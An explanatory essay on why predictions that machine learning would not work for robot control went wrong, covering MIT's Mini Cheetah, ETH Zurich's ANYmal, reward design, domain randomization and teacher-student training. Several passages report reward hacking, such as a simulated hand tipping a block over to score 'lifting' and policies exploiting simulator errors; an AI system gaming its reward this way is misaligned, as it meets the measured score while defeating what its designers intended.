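# Why predictions about where machine learning would not transfer went wrong

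## What do learning, control and transfer mean for a robot?

Robot learning is the use of machine learning to control machines such as legged robots, drones and mechanical arms. A machine learning program gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. These methods became famous for their results with images, games and text, and many roboticists long doubted that they would be much use for moving a body through the physical world. Robots with learned controllers now run, fly and handle household objects, though often unreliably. Some optimists were wrong too, notably about how soon machines would drive cars and fold laundry.

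The dispute was about embodied control, which means turning sensor readings into movements of a physical machine many times a second. Each movement changes what the robot's sensors will read next, and a small mistake leaves it in a slightly different place a moment later, so it cannot treat each reading separately the way a program that labels photographs can treat each picture. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, describes the process as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting.

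### One control cycle of a walking robot

The Mini Cheetah is a four-legged robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that is 30 cm tall and weighs 9 kg. It is a convenient example because two MIT teams have run it at high speed with very different software. It has twelve motors, three in each leg. Encoders measure the angle and speed of every joint, and an inertial sensor in the body measures acceleration and rotation. The software uses these readings to estimate how the body is moving, calculates a command for each motor, and then repeats the process with new readings.

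In *Highly Dynamic Quadruped Locomotion via Whole-Body Impulse Control and Model Predictive Control*, Kim, Di Carlo and colleagues (2019) used model-based control, which computes movements from engineers' equations for the robot's mechanics, without learning from data. Their program uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements, to estimate the body's position and velocity. A scheduler then sets which feet should be on the ground and when. Engineers specify a trot or a gallop by giving two numbers for each foot: when in the stride it touches down and how long it stays on the ground.

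Another formula sets where the foot lands. It puts the foot ahead of the shoulder by half the distance the body will cover while the foot is down. It then adds 0.03 times the difference between the actual and the commanded speed, so that a robot going too fast reaches further forward and slows down. A last term allows for turning.

With the footsteps settled, the program treats the whole robot as a single lump of mass and works out how hard each planted foot should push over the coming stride. It repeats this calculation 30 to 40 times a second. A more detailed set of equations, which includes the moving legs, converts the pushes into motor torques 500 times a second, and a simple controller at each joint makes corrections 40,000 times a second.

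People made a decision at every one of these points. For instance, the engineers simplified the lump-of-mass equations by assuming that the body stays nearly level, so that the onboard computer could solve them in time. The robot ran at 3.7 metres per second on a treadmill, and it briefly reached 4 before falling over.

Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced most of this machinery with a policy. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Control engineers call it a feedback controller. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it as *u* = π(*x*, *r*), where the command *u* depends on the current state *x* and a reference *r*, such as the speed the operator wants.

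On the Mini Cheetah the network takes in 42 numbers at each step: twelve joint angles, twelve joint speeds, three numbers for the direction of gravity, the twelve commands it issued last time, and three for the speed and turning rate that a person sets by remote control. It also receives the previous fifteen sets of readings, from which it can infer things that no sensor measures, such as how slippery the ground is. Fifty times a second it puts out twelve target angles, one per joint. A fixed formula turns each target into a torque:

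torque = 20 × (target angle − measured angle) − 0.5 × joint speed

A motionless joint that is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short of its target therefore gets 2 newton-metres of torque, out of the 17 its motor can deliver. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that most learned controllers for four-legged robots combine a slow network that sets the joint targets with a fast formula that turns them into torques.

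This controller learned its gait and foot placement in simulation, without a hand-written gait schedule or footstep rule. Training ran for 400 million time steps, equivalent to about 92 days of practice, and took under three hours on one graphics processor. The engineers still chose the inputs, set the 20 and the 0.5, and defined the score that training should maximise, with penalties for rolling, jerking and knocking one leg against another. Much of the mechanics has moved from the robot's computer into the training, because the simulator is itself built from mechanical equations. Ha and colleagues therefore warn against taking the common label "model-free" for such methods too literally.

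The learned controller reached 3.9 metres per second on flat ground, a record for the robot, but the two speeds are too close, and the tests too different, to rank the approaches. The approaches differ more in the labour they require. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) say that a hand-designed controller usually takes months for each new robot or even each new manoeuvre, whereas designing the score for their own learned walking took about two days. The equation-based approach has the advantage in assurance, because engineers can use control theory to prove that a system will settle back after a disturbance, or stay within set limits, as long as the errors in the model stay within assumed bounds. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee of this kind for policies learned by model-free trial and error. Many robots combine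 the two approaches, and Gammelli and colleagues describe a spectrum from structured, model-based designs to fully learned ones.

### Where a policy gets its data

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a small simulated quadruped for walking fast and efficiently, and it learned to walk in two to three hours. The designer chooses the reward but leaves the algorithm to find a way to maximize it, and the resulting behavior may not be what the designer wanted. Ha and colleagues note that a plain reward for moving forward often produces a simulated humanoid that glides with its joints vibrating, a gait no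 real motor could follow.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. For example, an arm can learn to lift a pot from recordings of the pot being lifted. The designer doesn't have to write a reward, but errors compound. A policy that strays slightly from the demonstrations reaches situations they don't cover, where it has nothing to copy and so strays further. The demonstrator can also be another network. Margolis and colleagues trained the Mini Cheetah's network to copy one that received the true friction and weight directly from the simulator.

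Human demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely. The operator may wear an exoskeleton whose movements a humanoid follows, or move in front of a camera; *ExtremControl* (2026) lists interfaces of both kinds. How much the person controls varies widely; the Mini Cheetah's operator, for example, sets a speed and direction while the policy controls the legs.

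Pretraining is training a model on broad data, and fine-tuning is training it further on a small amount of data for one task. *H-VLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model, which is pretrained on images and text and then trained to output robot movements. Its developers trained it on mixed recordings from one-armed and two-armed robots, then adapted it to one two-armed robot with 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks: picking up bottles, handing over an object and lifting a pot. This adaptation took about a day on four graphics processors.

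Researchers can test what each stage contributes but seldom do. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that researchers almost always evaluate pretrained robot models after fine-tuning. The report's model completed several tasks on real robots before any task-specific training, including a deformable-object task that was not in the training data.

### Three meanings of transfer

A method transfers when it has worked in one field and then works in another. Reinforcement learning with deep neural networks reached human-level scores on Atari video games before researchers used it to control legged robots. The Mini Cheetah robot's controller was trained with the same general method but reused no part of a game-playing network. Predictions that machine learning would not transfer to robots were about this kind of transfer.

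In transfer learning, what one system has learned is reused to help with a new task. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (Jaquier, Welle and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two fixed arms that have learned to place a box on a conveyor belt. A humanoid with two arms could reuse their coordination for the same job. It would probably gain nothing from it when learning to kick a ball, and the old experience might even make learning harder, which is called negative transfer. Pretraining and fine-tuning is transfer learning on a large scale.

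Roboticists also speak of sim-to-real transfer, moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot. The obstacle is the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the physical world that can make the policy fail on a real robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, trace this gap to many separate simplifications. Simulators usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid and simplify contact. They rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors weaker than in simulation. A policy may also earn a high reward by exploiting a simulator's errors. The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and on the robot. The performance gap can be small even when the simulator is crude, provided the policy is robust to the differences.

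The meaning of "transfer" is unsettled, and Jaquier and colleagues count moving a policy from simulation to a real robot as a form of transfer learning. Predictions are easier to judge if this is kept separate from the transfer of a method, because a policy can fail on the real robot even when the method that trained it is sound. Hwangbo and colleagues saw this on ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Policies trained in a simulator with idealised motors could not take one step on the real robot without falling, and neither could policies trained with carefully hand-tuned motor equations. The robot walked when the team kept the training procedure the same but simulated the motors with a model learned from under four minutes of recordings.

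### Four ways to say that learning does not work

A person who says that learning does not work for robots may mean any of four things.

- **Learning does not work here now.** This is a report on the present, and anyone can check it by looking at what robots do. A fair report for 2009 would have been that learning contributed little to walking on rough ground. In that year DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, ended a programme called Learning Locomotion. Four of its six teams finished with satisfactory results, but learning made up only a small portion of the control software, as Ha and colleagues recount.
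- **Learning cannot work with the present data and hardware.** This names a missing ingredient. A success that depended on a much larger dataset or a better motor does not refute it.
- **Learning will not work before a given date.** This is a forecast. It needs a judgement about how quickly the missing ingredients will arrive, as well as about what is missing.
- **Learning cannot work at all.** This covers every future dataset, computer and algorithm, so it needs an argument from principle. One success refutes it for the task in question, while any number of failures is compatible with its being false.

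The claim that learning cannot work at all implies the other three claims, but they do not imply it. Walking robots show how much the claims can differ. At the start of 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning for legged robots was still mainly limited to simulation, with a few fairly simple exceptions. Learning a complex skill on a real robot typically took weeks or months of running time, and the robot could make sudden, chaotic movements during training. Ibarz and colleagues add that repeated falls quickly damage the hardware.

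This was about as good as evidence gets that learned walking did not yet work on complex real robots. It was also fair evidence that it could not work with present means, so long as the data had to come from the robot's own practice. But it was very weak evidence about whether learning could ever control such a machine, because the months of practice required could be reduced. An argument that learning could not work in principle would have had to show something different, for example that no adequate network could compute its commands in time. The network that Hwangbo and colleagues used needed only 25 millionths of a second.

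The paper that described the obstacle also removed it by training the policy in a simulator. The simulator ran roughly a thousand times faster than real time on a personal computer with one graphics processor, and no training session lasted more than eleven hours. The resulting policy beat ANYmal's speed record by 25 per cent. The figure of months also turned out to apply only to particular algorithms, since by 2020 Ibarz and colleagues could cite small quadrupeds that had learned to walk from two hours of real-world data, and in one case from five minutes.

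Some careful doubts fit none of the four claims. In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) asked where enough good training data would come from, and how to ensure that policies would carry over from simulation to reality or from one robot to another. They left these questions open, and later success does not mean they were wrong to ask them.

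A success also supports only limited conclusions. ANYmal's walking disproved the claim that learning could never make such a robot walk, but it did not show what learning could do with hands, cloth or crowded streets, or even with ANYmal's other movements. A network from one training session did not generalise across tasks, so the team had to train a separate policy, which took about a week to develop, to get the robot back on its feet after a fall.

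## Who said learning would not help robots, and what were their reasons?

Doubts about what robots could learn to do go back at least to the late 1980s. Most writers who expressed them in print described what the methods of their day could not do, rather than claiming that learning could never work. Several of these writers worked on robot learning themselves.

The most famous doubt, now called Moravec's paradox, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has had vastly longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract reasoning. The paradox is about which abilities are hard for machines, not about learning, and it is compatible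 with either programming the hard ones or having machines learn them.

Researchers often wanted a robot to learn a complete mapping from what it perceived to what it did next, starting from no knowledge. In *The Role of Learning in Autonomous Robots* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks called this very difficult for real robots. He also thought much of it unnecessary, because a robot's designers already know a great deal that it need not learn, though he still left plenty for robots to learn. In *Real Robots, Real Learning Problems*, Brooks and Mataric (1993) sorted learning methods into four types, by how much structure the engineers build in and what kind of information the robot learns, and discussed how well they worked on physical robots.

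### How strong were the claims?

Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, gave the bluntest report that learning did not yet work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), he said that whenever people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this was right at least 70 per cent of the time. But he saw no reason why the method couldn't work given more time, and he invited people to ask him again in a few years.

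*From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) made the broadest case that existing learning methods were not enough for robots. Its twenty authors included prominent roboticists and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They argued that the usual practice of applying learning methods to a new field does not extend straightforwardly to robots. Outside well-defined settings such as a warehouse, a factory floor or the carefully mapped streets of a sunny city, learned systems had proved about as brittle as hand-engineered ones. But they also pointed out that animals learn complicated tasks from very few examples without endangering themselves, which implies that learning with a body is possible.

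Few forecasts came with a date. *Overview* (McCormac, 2016), a report on a workshop about deep learning in robotics, mentions one, but it concerns neural networks in general. Larry Jackel, who had worked on NVIDIA's self-driving system, had once bet the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik that people in their right minds would still be using neural networks in ten years, and he won. The closest forecast about robots has no date. *NIPS 2016 Highlights* (Hendrich, 2017), a set of slides about a machine learning conference, gives a short outlook for deep learning after its notes on a tutorial by Andrew Ng, then at Baidu. The outlook places robust real-world applications of reinforcement learning "far in the future", which is too vague to be judged right or wrong.

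The closest thing to a claim that learning cannot work at all is a joke from the same conference. After a talk on computing movements from a robot's dynamics, someone asked the speaker, probably Emo Todorov, whether he would also try deep neural networks. Hendrich, who warned that he was writing from memory, recalled him answering roughly that neural networks can approximate any function, so there must be one that turns any title into a complete paper that *Nature* will accept, but he was not going to look for it. The speaker was accepting that a suitable network exists while arguing that this is no reason to expect to find it.

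Some critics complained that deep learning was getting in the way of scientific insight, an objection that would stand even if learned robots worked perfectly. Roboticists debated the question at the 2019 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). In *The Pervasiveness of Deep Learning in Robotics Research Does Not Impede Scientific Insights*, Stewart Jamieson defended deep learning and set out the opposing argument that nobody can interpret what happens inside a trained network, so solving a problem with one teaches roboticists nothing about the problem. Jamieson replied that networks do form meaningful internal structures. For example, one trained to drive from raw video had developed a detector for the edge of the road.

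### Too many trials and too little data

The most common argument against learned control was that deep reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts, more than a physical robot can make.

Irpan gave figures for how many attempts learning took. Rainbow, which at the time needed the least play of the well-known Atari-playing programs, took 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach a human score on the median game. Most people pick up these games within minutes. Simulated robots took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn simple movements, even though the program received the exact position of every joint and did not have to interpret camera images. Irpan estimated that training a set of simulated runners at the company DeepMind took about 6,400 processor-hours.

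Sünderhauf and colleagues calculated how long a real robot arm would need to learn, from camera images, to reach for a target. In simulation this took about 50 million steps, which a cluster of processors completed in 24 hours. The real arm would have needed 53 days of running day and night, and several times that if the researchers had also compared different training settings, as they did in simulation.

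By this argument, trial-and-error learning would fail wherever experience is hard to collect, which Irpan thought was true of most real-world settings. He made an exception for games and simulators, where experience is easy to generate. The argument therefore applied to robots only to the extent that training them in simulation would not work.

A robot can also have plenty of data of the wrong kind. Roy and colleagues pointed out that much of learning theory assumes a system's training examples and the ones it meets later come from the same distribution. A robot at any moment sees only its own surroundings, which keep changing, partly because of what the robot does, so however long it trains, it will meet things its data did not cover.

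Irpan also worried that learned skills could not be reused. Developers with a new image task could start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and would probably do well. Control had nothing comparable, and he wrote that the field had yet to have its "ImageNet for control" moment. A program that had mastered one Atari game was no use for another. These arguments predicted that learned robots might do well on the tasks and in the places they had trained on, but would stay confined to them.

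### Robots that break

Sünderhauf and colleagues wrote that methods that need so much practice were hard to use outside simulation, partly because research robots and the people who handle them are fragile. Roy and colleagues argued more generally that a robot's actions can do lasting damage because it exchanges energy with its surroundings. Some actions carry an extreme penalty that the robot cannot know about beforehand, and a bad enough accident ends the learning altogether.

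Breakage did not stop engineers from experimenting. Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics, which built many of the best-known walking robots. In a recorded lecture to an MIT class, titled *Marc Raibert*, he said that his company designed every robot to "get bashed to bits" and employed staff to repair them daily. The first test of how one robot responded to a push damaged a new employee's vintage BMW, and the company paid $5,000 for repairs.

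But engineers chose each of those tests and could learn a lot from a single crash. A program that needs a million attempts, most of them bad, is in a much worse position. This was a reason to expect learning by trial and error on the physical machine to fail for large or delicate robots, but it did not count against learning from recorded demonstrations or making the mistakes in a simulator.

### The reality gap

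Training in simulation could avoid both the many physical trials and the damage, so much of the sceptics' case depended on the reality gap. Sünderhauf and colleagues found this gap even in the simple reaching task, where the simulator's images differed visibly from the real camera's.

Raibert's reservations were about mechanics. Boston Dynamics had detailed simulators and had checked some of them against real robots, but its engineers used them for broad questions about dynamics. He thought that simulating gear slack, flexing parts and every subtlety of a hydraulic actuator took so much effort that it usually kept engineers from their real work. His engineers studied those details by running experiments on the robot.

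According to this argument, either a policy that does well in simulation will fail on the robot, or engineers will spend so long perfecting the simulator that learning saves them nothing. This assumes that a policy needs an accurate simulator. Irpan and Sünderhauf and colleagues both cited work that questioned this assumption by using domain randomization, in which a policy trains on many randomly altered versions of a simulator and so cannot come to depend on the peculiarities of any one. Irpan also concluded from DeepMind's runners that adding variations to a task can make it easier to learn well, because the policy can no longer overfit to a single setting. In 2018 this research was promising but had few results on real robots, and a reader could reasonably have expected it to succeed or to fail.

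### Bad rewards and bad luck

Irpan gave two more reasons, which apply to deep reinforcement learning in general. The first is that rewards are hard to write. In one experiment, a simulated hand was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the policy learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block.

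The other reason is that training was unreliable. Irpan ran the same program ten times on one of the simplest control problems, balancing a pendulum upright, and changed only the random starting numbers. Three of the ten runs failed. He remarked that the field counted a 30 per cent failure rate as working. When a run failed, a researcher could not easily tell whether the cause was a bug, a poor choice of settings or chance. Irpan took six weeks to reproduce one published algorithm, although he had expected to take two or three and could ask its first author questions.

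These were reasons to expect newcomers to fail. An expert with many computers could keep running the program until it worked, but an ordinary engineering team trying the method on its own problem would probably give up. Irpan had such teams in mind when he answered people who asked him for advice.

### No guarantees

At the 2016 workshop that McCormac described, "Are the Sceptics Right?", one of the main worries of the self-described sceptics was the lack of guaranteed behaviour. The most outspoken was Nicholas Roy, who five years later was first author on *From Machine Learning to Robotics*. He seemed to favour a model-based approach like the one aircraft engineers use for safety. The panel disagreed, saying that nobody can test every situation a car might meet, so regulators would have to set a statistical limit, such as a number of crashes per million miles. Some participants added that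 human drivers kill so many people that a learned driver could do a lot of good without meeting aviation standards.

According to *Highlights of NIPS 2016*, a conference report by the language technology company AYLIEN, Ng had a similar worry. He thought a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands might do something fatal in a situation unlike any in its training data. But he drew a narrower conclusion, recommending learning to spot obstacles and a conventional planning program to steer.

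In the ICRA debate, Jamieson answered that learning methods might eventually provide the guarantees they lacked. Researchers had already trained neural networks to control a system while guaranteeing its stability, and others had made some progress on getting networks to estimate their own uncertainty.

This argument predicted that learned robots would not be approved for use around people, which requires someone to vouch for the machine in advance. A learned robot could run and climb for years without anyone being able to prove that it would not fall on a child tomorrow, so videos of impressive demonstrations are weak evidence against this argument.

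### Classical methods were already good

Irpan compared DeepMind's runners with a 2012 program that controlled similar simulated bodies by planning. The program needed no training and computed each movement in nearly real time on 2012 hardware, and he thought its results held up well. He conceded that the comparison was unfair, because the planner could use the simulator itself as a perfect model of the world. But someone who only wants a working robot may not care about fairness, and he asked why anyone should bother to train a policy if planning with a model helps so much.

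His other example was Boston Dynamics, whose papers described classical optimization and control, though people kept assuming that its robots used reinforcement learning. Its four-legged robot Spot had appeared at NIPS in 2016, and AYLIEN reported that traditional planning algorithms had been enough to win over a hall full of machine learning enthusiasts.

Raibert said in his MIT lecture that part of his engineers' method was to divide the control problem into many regions and write a separate controller for each. Each controller could then be fairly simple, and several programmers could work at once.

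The prediction was that learning would add little wherever engineers had a good model, so how much it ruled out depended on how often they had one. Sünderhauf and colleagues described physics-based models as broadly applicable and needing very little data, but brittle when the robot has to touch things, because the models need accurate values for properties such as mass and friction that the robot cannot easily measure. Dieter Fox, a co-author, told the 2016 workshop that this kind of brittleness had changed his mind. Model-based programs for tracking a human hand were supposed to have bounded errors but in practice needed a good initial guess, and a neural network that processed single frames was much more robust.

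Boston Dynamics did not reject learning on principle either. When a student asked Raibert whether he planned to use deep reinforcement learning, he answered, "I'm sure we will use learning before too long." The company was already doing a little, and he expected the first serious use to be improving the boundaries between controllers, which people had drawn by very simple rules. In late 2020 he and a colleague gave the *Keynote* (Raibert and Kuindersma, 2020) at a workshop on real-world reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *Boston Dynamics*, a newsletter article that discusses the talk, describes an approach still based on models, computation done in advance and careful engineering. The speakers also listed possible uses for learning, including correcting the models with data from the robot and optimizing the hardware.

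### What happened to the claims in the retelling

Irpan's figure of 70 per cent described how often the right advice to people who brought him a problem was to use another method. A summary carried by the blog Curated SQL soon turned it into a failure rate, attributing to him the view that deep reinforcement learning systems "just don't work" about 70 per cent of the time. The failure rate he measured, on the pendulum, was 30 per cent, based on a handful of runs on a toy problem.

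Sünderhauf and colleagues recalled a rather sceptical mood at a robotics conference in Rome in 2015, which prompted them to organise the 2016 workshop. By then, they wrote, there were "hardly any skeptics left". McCormac gave a similar account. When the organisers' guest Pieter Abbeel asked the sceptics to raise their hands, only about five to ten of the 150 to 200 people in the room did so.

But these people had chosen to attend a workshop on deep learning, and the question did not separate perception from control. Much of the enthusiasm was about perception, as with Fox's hands. McCormac described the prevailing view as being that roboticists should supply structure and physical constraints and let deep learning work within them. Someone who held that view could have kept a hand down and still doubted that a network would ever command a robot's legs directly. The vote shows that roboticists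 had accepted deep learning as a tool, but it is poor evidence of what they expected from learned control.

### Who expected the opposite?

Abbeel, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the AI company OpenAI, was the clearest optimist at the workshop. He thought deep learning could be a step toward a more general form of robot intelligence, citing the number of breakthroughs in artificial intelligence over the previous five years. He also predicted that within about five years there would probably be a reliable way to detect when a network had met conditions it was not equipped for.

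John Leonard, a roboticist who helped open the workshop, said he had been very much a sceptic until five months earlier. He changed his mind when he saw NVIDIA's system turn raw camera images into driving commands. He said people now ignored deep learning at their peril, though he expected older probabilistic methods to remain important.

Others were both pessimistic and optimistic. Irpan described his outlook as a lot of short-term pessimism balanced by even more long-term optimism. Roy and colleagues listed what made robots hard for machine learning, but concluded that robots would be a key driver of its progress.

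Two posts on a blog at the Technion, an Israeli university, show how much informed people still disagreed. About two years after Irpan's essay, Chen Tessler wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems the essay raised, with algorithms that needed less data, learned from recorded experience or from people's preferences, and coped with unfamiliar conditions. *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?* described the pessimists' view that the method worked only with huge amounts of data, on problems where a program could overfit to the test, and found no sign so far that they were wrong. Tessler judged progress by new algorithms, while the second post considered whether the field was any closer to systems that act in the real world.

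## How did learning come to control walking, running and flying robots?

Most of the best-known learned controllers for legged robots and racing drones were trained in simulation, which avoided the millions of physical trials and the breakages that had worried the sceptics. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, developed much of the method between 2019 and 2022 on the four-legged robot ANYmal.

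### Training a walking policy

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) give an unusually complete account of their training method in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal at once on one graphics processor. The copies walked on square tiles, each 8 metres wide, with flat ground, slopes, rough ground, scattered blocks or stairs. Each copy was given a random speed and heading to follow. If it walked off the edge of its tile, it started next time on a harder one, and if it covered less than half the distance it should have, it went back to an easier one. The stairs therefore grew from 5 cm steps to 20 cm as the policy improved.

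Fifty times a second, the policy receives the same kinds of readings as the Mini Cheetah's network, plus the robot's speed and rotation and the height of the ground at 108 points around the body. Like that network, it outputs a target angle for each joint. The simulator computes the resulting movement, and the program scores it with a weighted sum of nine terms.

| What the term measures | Formula | Weight |
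|---|---|---|
| Match to the commanded forward and sideways speed | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 1 |
| Match to the commanded turning rate | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 0.5 |
| Body moving up or down | −speed² | 4 |
| Body rolling or pitching | −rate² | 0.05 |
| Joint movement | −acceleration² − speed² | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | −torque² | 0.00002 |
| Changes in the target angles | −(rate of change)² | 0.25 |
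| Knees, shanks or feet knocking into things | −number of collisions | 0.001 |
| Long steps | sum over the feet of (time in the air − 0.5 s) | 2 |

A robot told to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second gets 1 point from the first term if it does exactly that, 0.37 points at half the speed, and 0.02 if it stands still. It loses 0.36 points if it bobs up and down at 0.3 metres per second, which is nearly all it would get for walking at half speed. No term specifies a gait, yet training always produced a trot. Training also often produced odd behaviour, such as dragging a leg, and the team had to adjust the terms' weights to get a policy fit for the real robot.

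After every copy has taken 24 steps of the control loop, about half a second of walking, the program pauses to improve the policy. A second network, called the critic, predicts how much reward will follow each situation. The algorithm makes commands more likely if they led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if they led to less. It changes the policy only a little each time, and then the copies continue with the new version. Engineers need the critic only during training, so they leave it off the real robot.

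The amount of practice in one training run is easy to work out:

4,096 robots × 24 steps × 1,500 updates = 147 million steps

147 million steps ÷ 50 steps per second = 2.9 million seconds, or about 34 days

The run took under 20 minutes, so experience built up more than 2,400 times faster than in real life. Each copy of the robot walked for only 12 minutes. Sünderhauf and colleagues had estimated that training a real arm on a reaching task would take 53 days. The walking run used almost three times as many steps as that task, though its policy did not have to interpret camera images.

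Adding robots helps only up to a point. If the total number of steps per update stays fixed, more robots means a shorter stretch of walking from each. The algorithm learned poorly when that stretch was less than about half a second, which was too short to show whether a movement had worked. Between 2,000 and 4,000 robots gave the best balance of speed and quality for this task.

### Crossing the reality gap

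The usual precaution is domain randomization, which varies the simulator so that a policy cannot depend on any one version of it. Hwangbo and colleagues took masses and similar properties from ANYmal's design files, which left out cables and electronics, so they expected errors of up to about 20 per cent. To allow for these errors, they trained on 30 versions of the robot, changing the mass of each part by up to 15 per cent and shifting centres of mass and joints by up to 2 cm. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction coefficient of the ground between 0.5 and 1.25, added up to 10 cm of error to each height measurement, and pushed each robot at up to 1 metre per second every ten seconds.

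Delays matter too, because a correction that arrives late can make a wobble worse. Hwangbo and colleagues included delays in their learned motor model, which predicts a joint's torque from the joint's speed and distance from its target, measured now and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. Its average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an idealised motor that responds instantly. Engineers can also measure a delay and add it to the simulation. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) timed the messages to the motors of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot and delayed every simulated command by 5 milliseconds.

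Randomization can make a policy more cautious or less precise than any single robot requires, because the policy must work on slippery and grippy floors and with heavy and light bodies. Engineers therefore tend to measure what they can and randomize the rest. Miller and colleagues randomized ground friction and body mass but not joint friction or motor limits. To set those, they ran Spot through scripted movements and had a search program adjust eight numbers in the simulator until the simulated joint movements had nearly the same statistical distribution as the real ones. They needed only one round of measurement and adjustment.

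### A teacher with extra information

A walking robot's sensors do not provide all the information it needs. A robot without cameras cannot detect a step until a foot hits it, and even a camera does not measure how slippery the ground is. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) tried to train a blind policy on rough ground by reinforcement learning alone, but it failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time.

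They first trained a teacher policy that received privileged information from the simulator, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the forces on the feet and the friction. This policy learned quickly. Then they trained a student policy that received only a history of what the real robot can measure, as the Mini Cheetah's network did. A foot that stops too early or slides too far changes those measurements.

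The student learned by imitation. At each moment the program compared the student's command *a* with the teacher's command *ā*, and the student's internal summary of the ground *l* with the teacher's summary *l̄*, and it reduced the error

(*ā* − *a*)² + (*l̄* − *l*)²

The student walked while the teacher supplied the correct action for every situation the student got into. This avoids the compounding errors that usually occur in imitation learning. Ha and colleagues trace the idea to an earlier method called "learning by cheating", which trained its teacher on expert demonstrations, whereas Lee's team trained theirs by trial and error.

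Moving the policy to hardware is then fairly simple. The engineers copy the student's network onto the robot's computer, connect it to the real sensors and motors, and stop training. Hwangbo's policy for getting up after a fall worked on the real ANYmal at the first attempt. But Rudin's policy relied on a height map that the real robot built from laser scans, and the map was so poor when the robot moved fast that the team limited it to 0.6 metres per second.

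### ANYmal, from the laboratory floor to a mountain

The 2019 ANYmal results came from flat ground indoors. The robot's speed record rose from 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second, and Hwangbo and colleagues compared their learned policy with the best existing model-based controller on the same robot. Given the same series of random speed commands, the older controller's speed error was about 95 per cent larger, and it used an average of 11.7 newton-metres of torque, against 8.2 for the learned policy. The learned policy kept the knees 10 to 15 degrees straighter, which saves effort. The engineers could not copy this posture in the older controller without making the robot fall much more often. In a separate test, the robot got back on its feet from all nine awkward positions the team put it in, including one that was almost upside down.

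Lee's team took ANYmal outdoors in 2020. Their simulator contained only hard ground, such as hills and steps, yet the blind policy walked through mud, snow, rubble, undergrowth and running water. On moss it averaged 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for a model-based controller. In thick vegetation the model-based controller failed, while the learned policy kept walking at 0.25 metres per second. The robot could still climb a 13 cm step when carrying almost a quarter of its own weight, a 10 kg load that nobody had simulated. Two robots also used the policy in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground search competition, and completed four one-hour missions without the policy failing.

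This is the strongest early evidence against the view that a simulator must reproduce every detail that matters outside, since the team did not have to simulate mud. But they reused the learned motor model, and in the 2019 work, policies trained without an accurate model of the motors had made the robot fall at the first step. Apparently a simulator has to model the robot's own body accurately, but variety in training can make up for a lot of missing detail about the ground.

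The 2020 controller was also only partly learned. Engineers wrote a basic up-and-down stepping motion for each foot, with a rhythm taken from an older controller, and the network adjusted the motion's timing and shape. The robot could only trot, and because it had no vision, it would have walked off a cliff if directed towards one.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, gave the robot a map of the ground made from camera or laser scanner data. Such maps are often wrong. Snow can leave a hole in them, and tall grass can look like a solid wall. The student policy therefore trained with maps that contained noise, gaps and false obstacles, and learned to rely on what it sensed through its legs when the map was unhelpful. It walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice the blind policy's 0.6, and reliably climbed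 steps of 30.5 cm, whereas the blind policy began to fail at 20 cm.

The team then took ANYmal up the Etzel, a Swiss mountain, on a 2.2 km loop with 120 metres of climbing. The robot finished in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner gives for people. It stopped only to have its batteries replaced and a loose shoe fixed. Miki and colleagues report no falls on this hike or in any of their other outdoor runs.

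Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds* quotes Joonho Lee, who worked on all three projects, as saying that he was not a huge fan of reinforcement learning but that "the robustness we can gain from such a model-free method was incredible".

### Cassie runs 5 km

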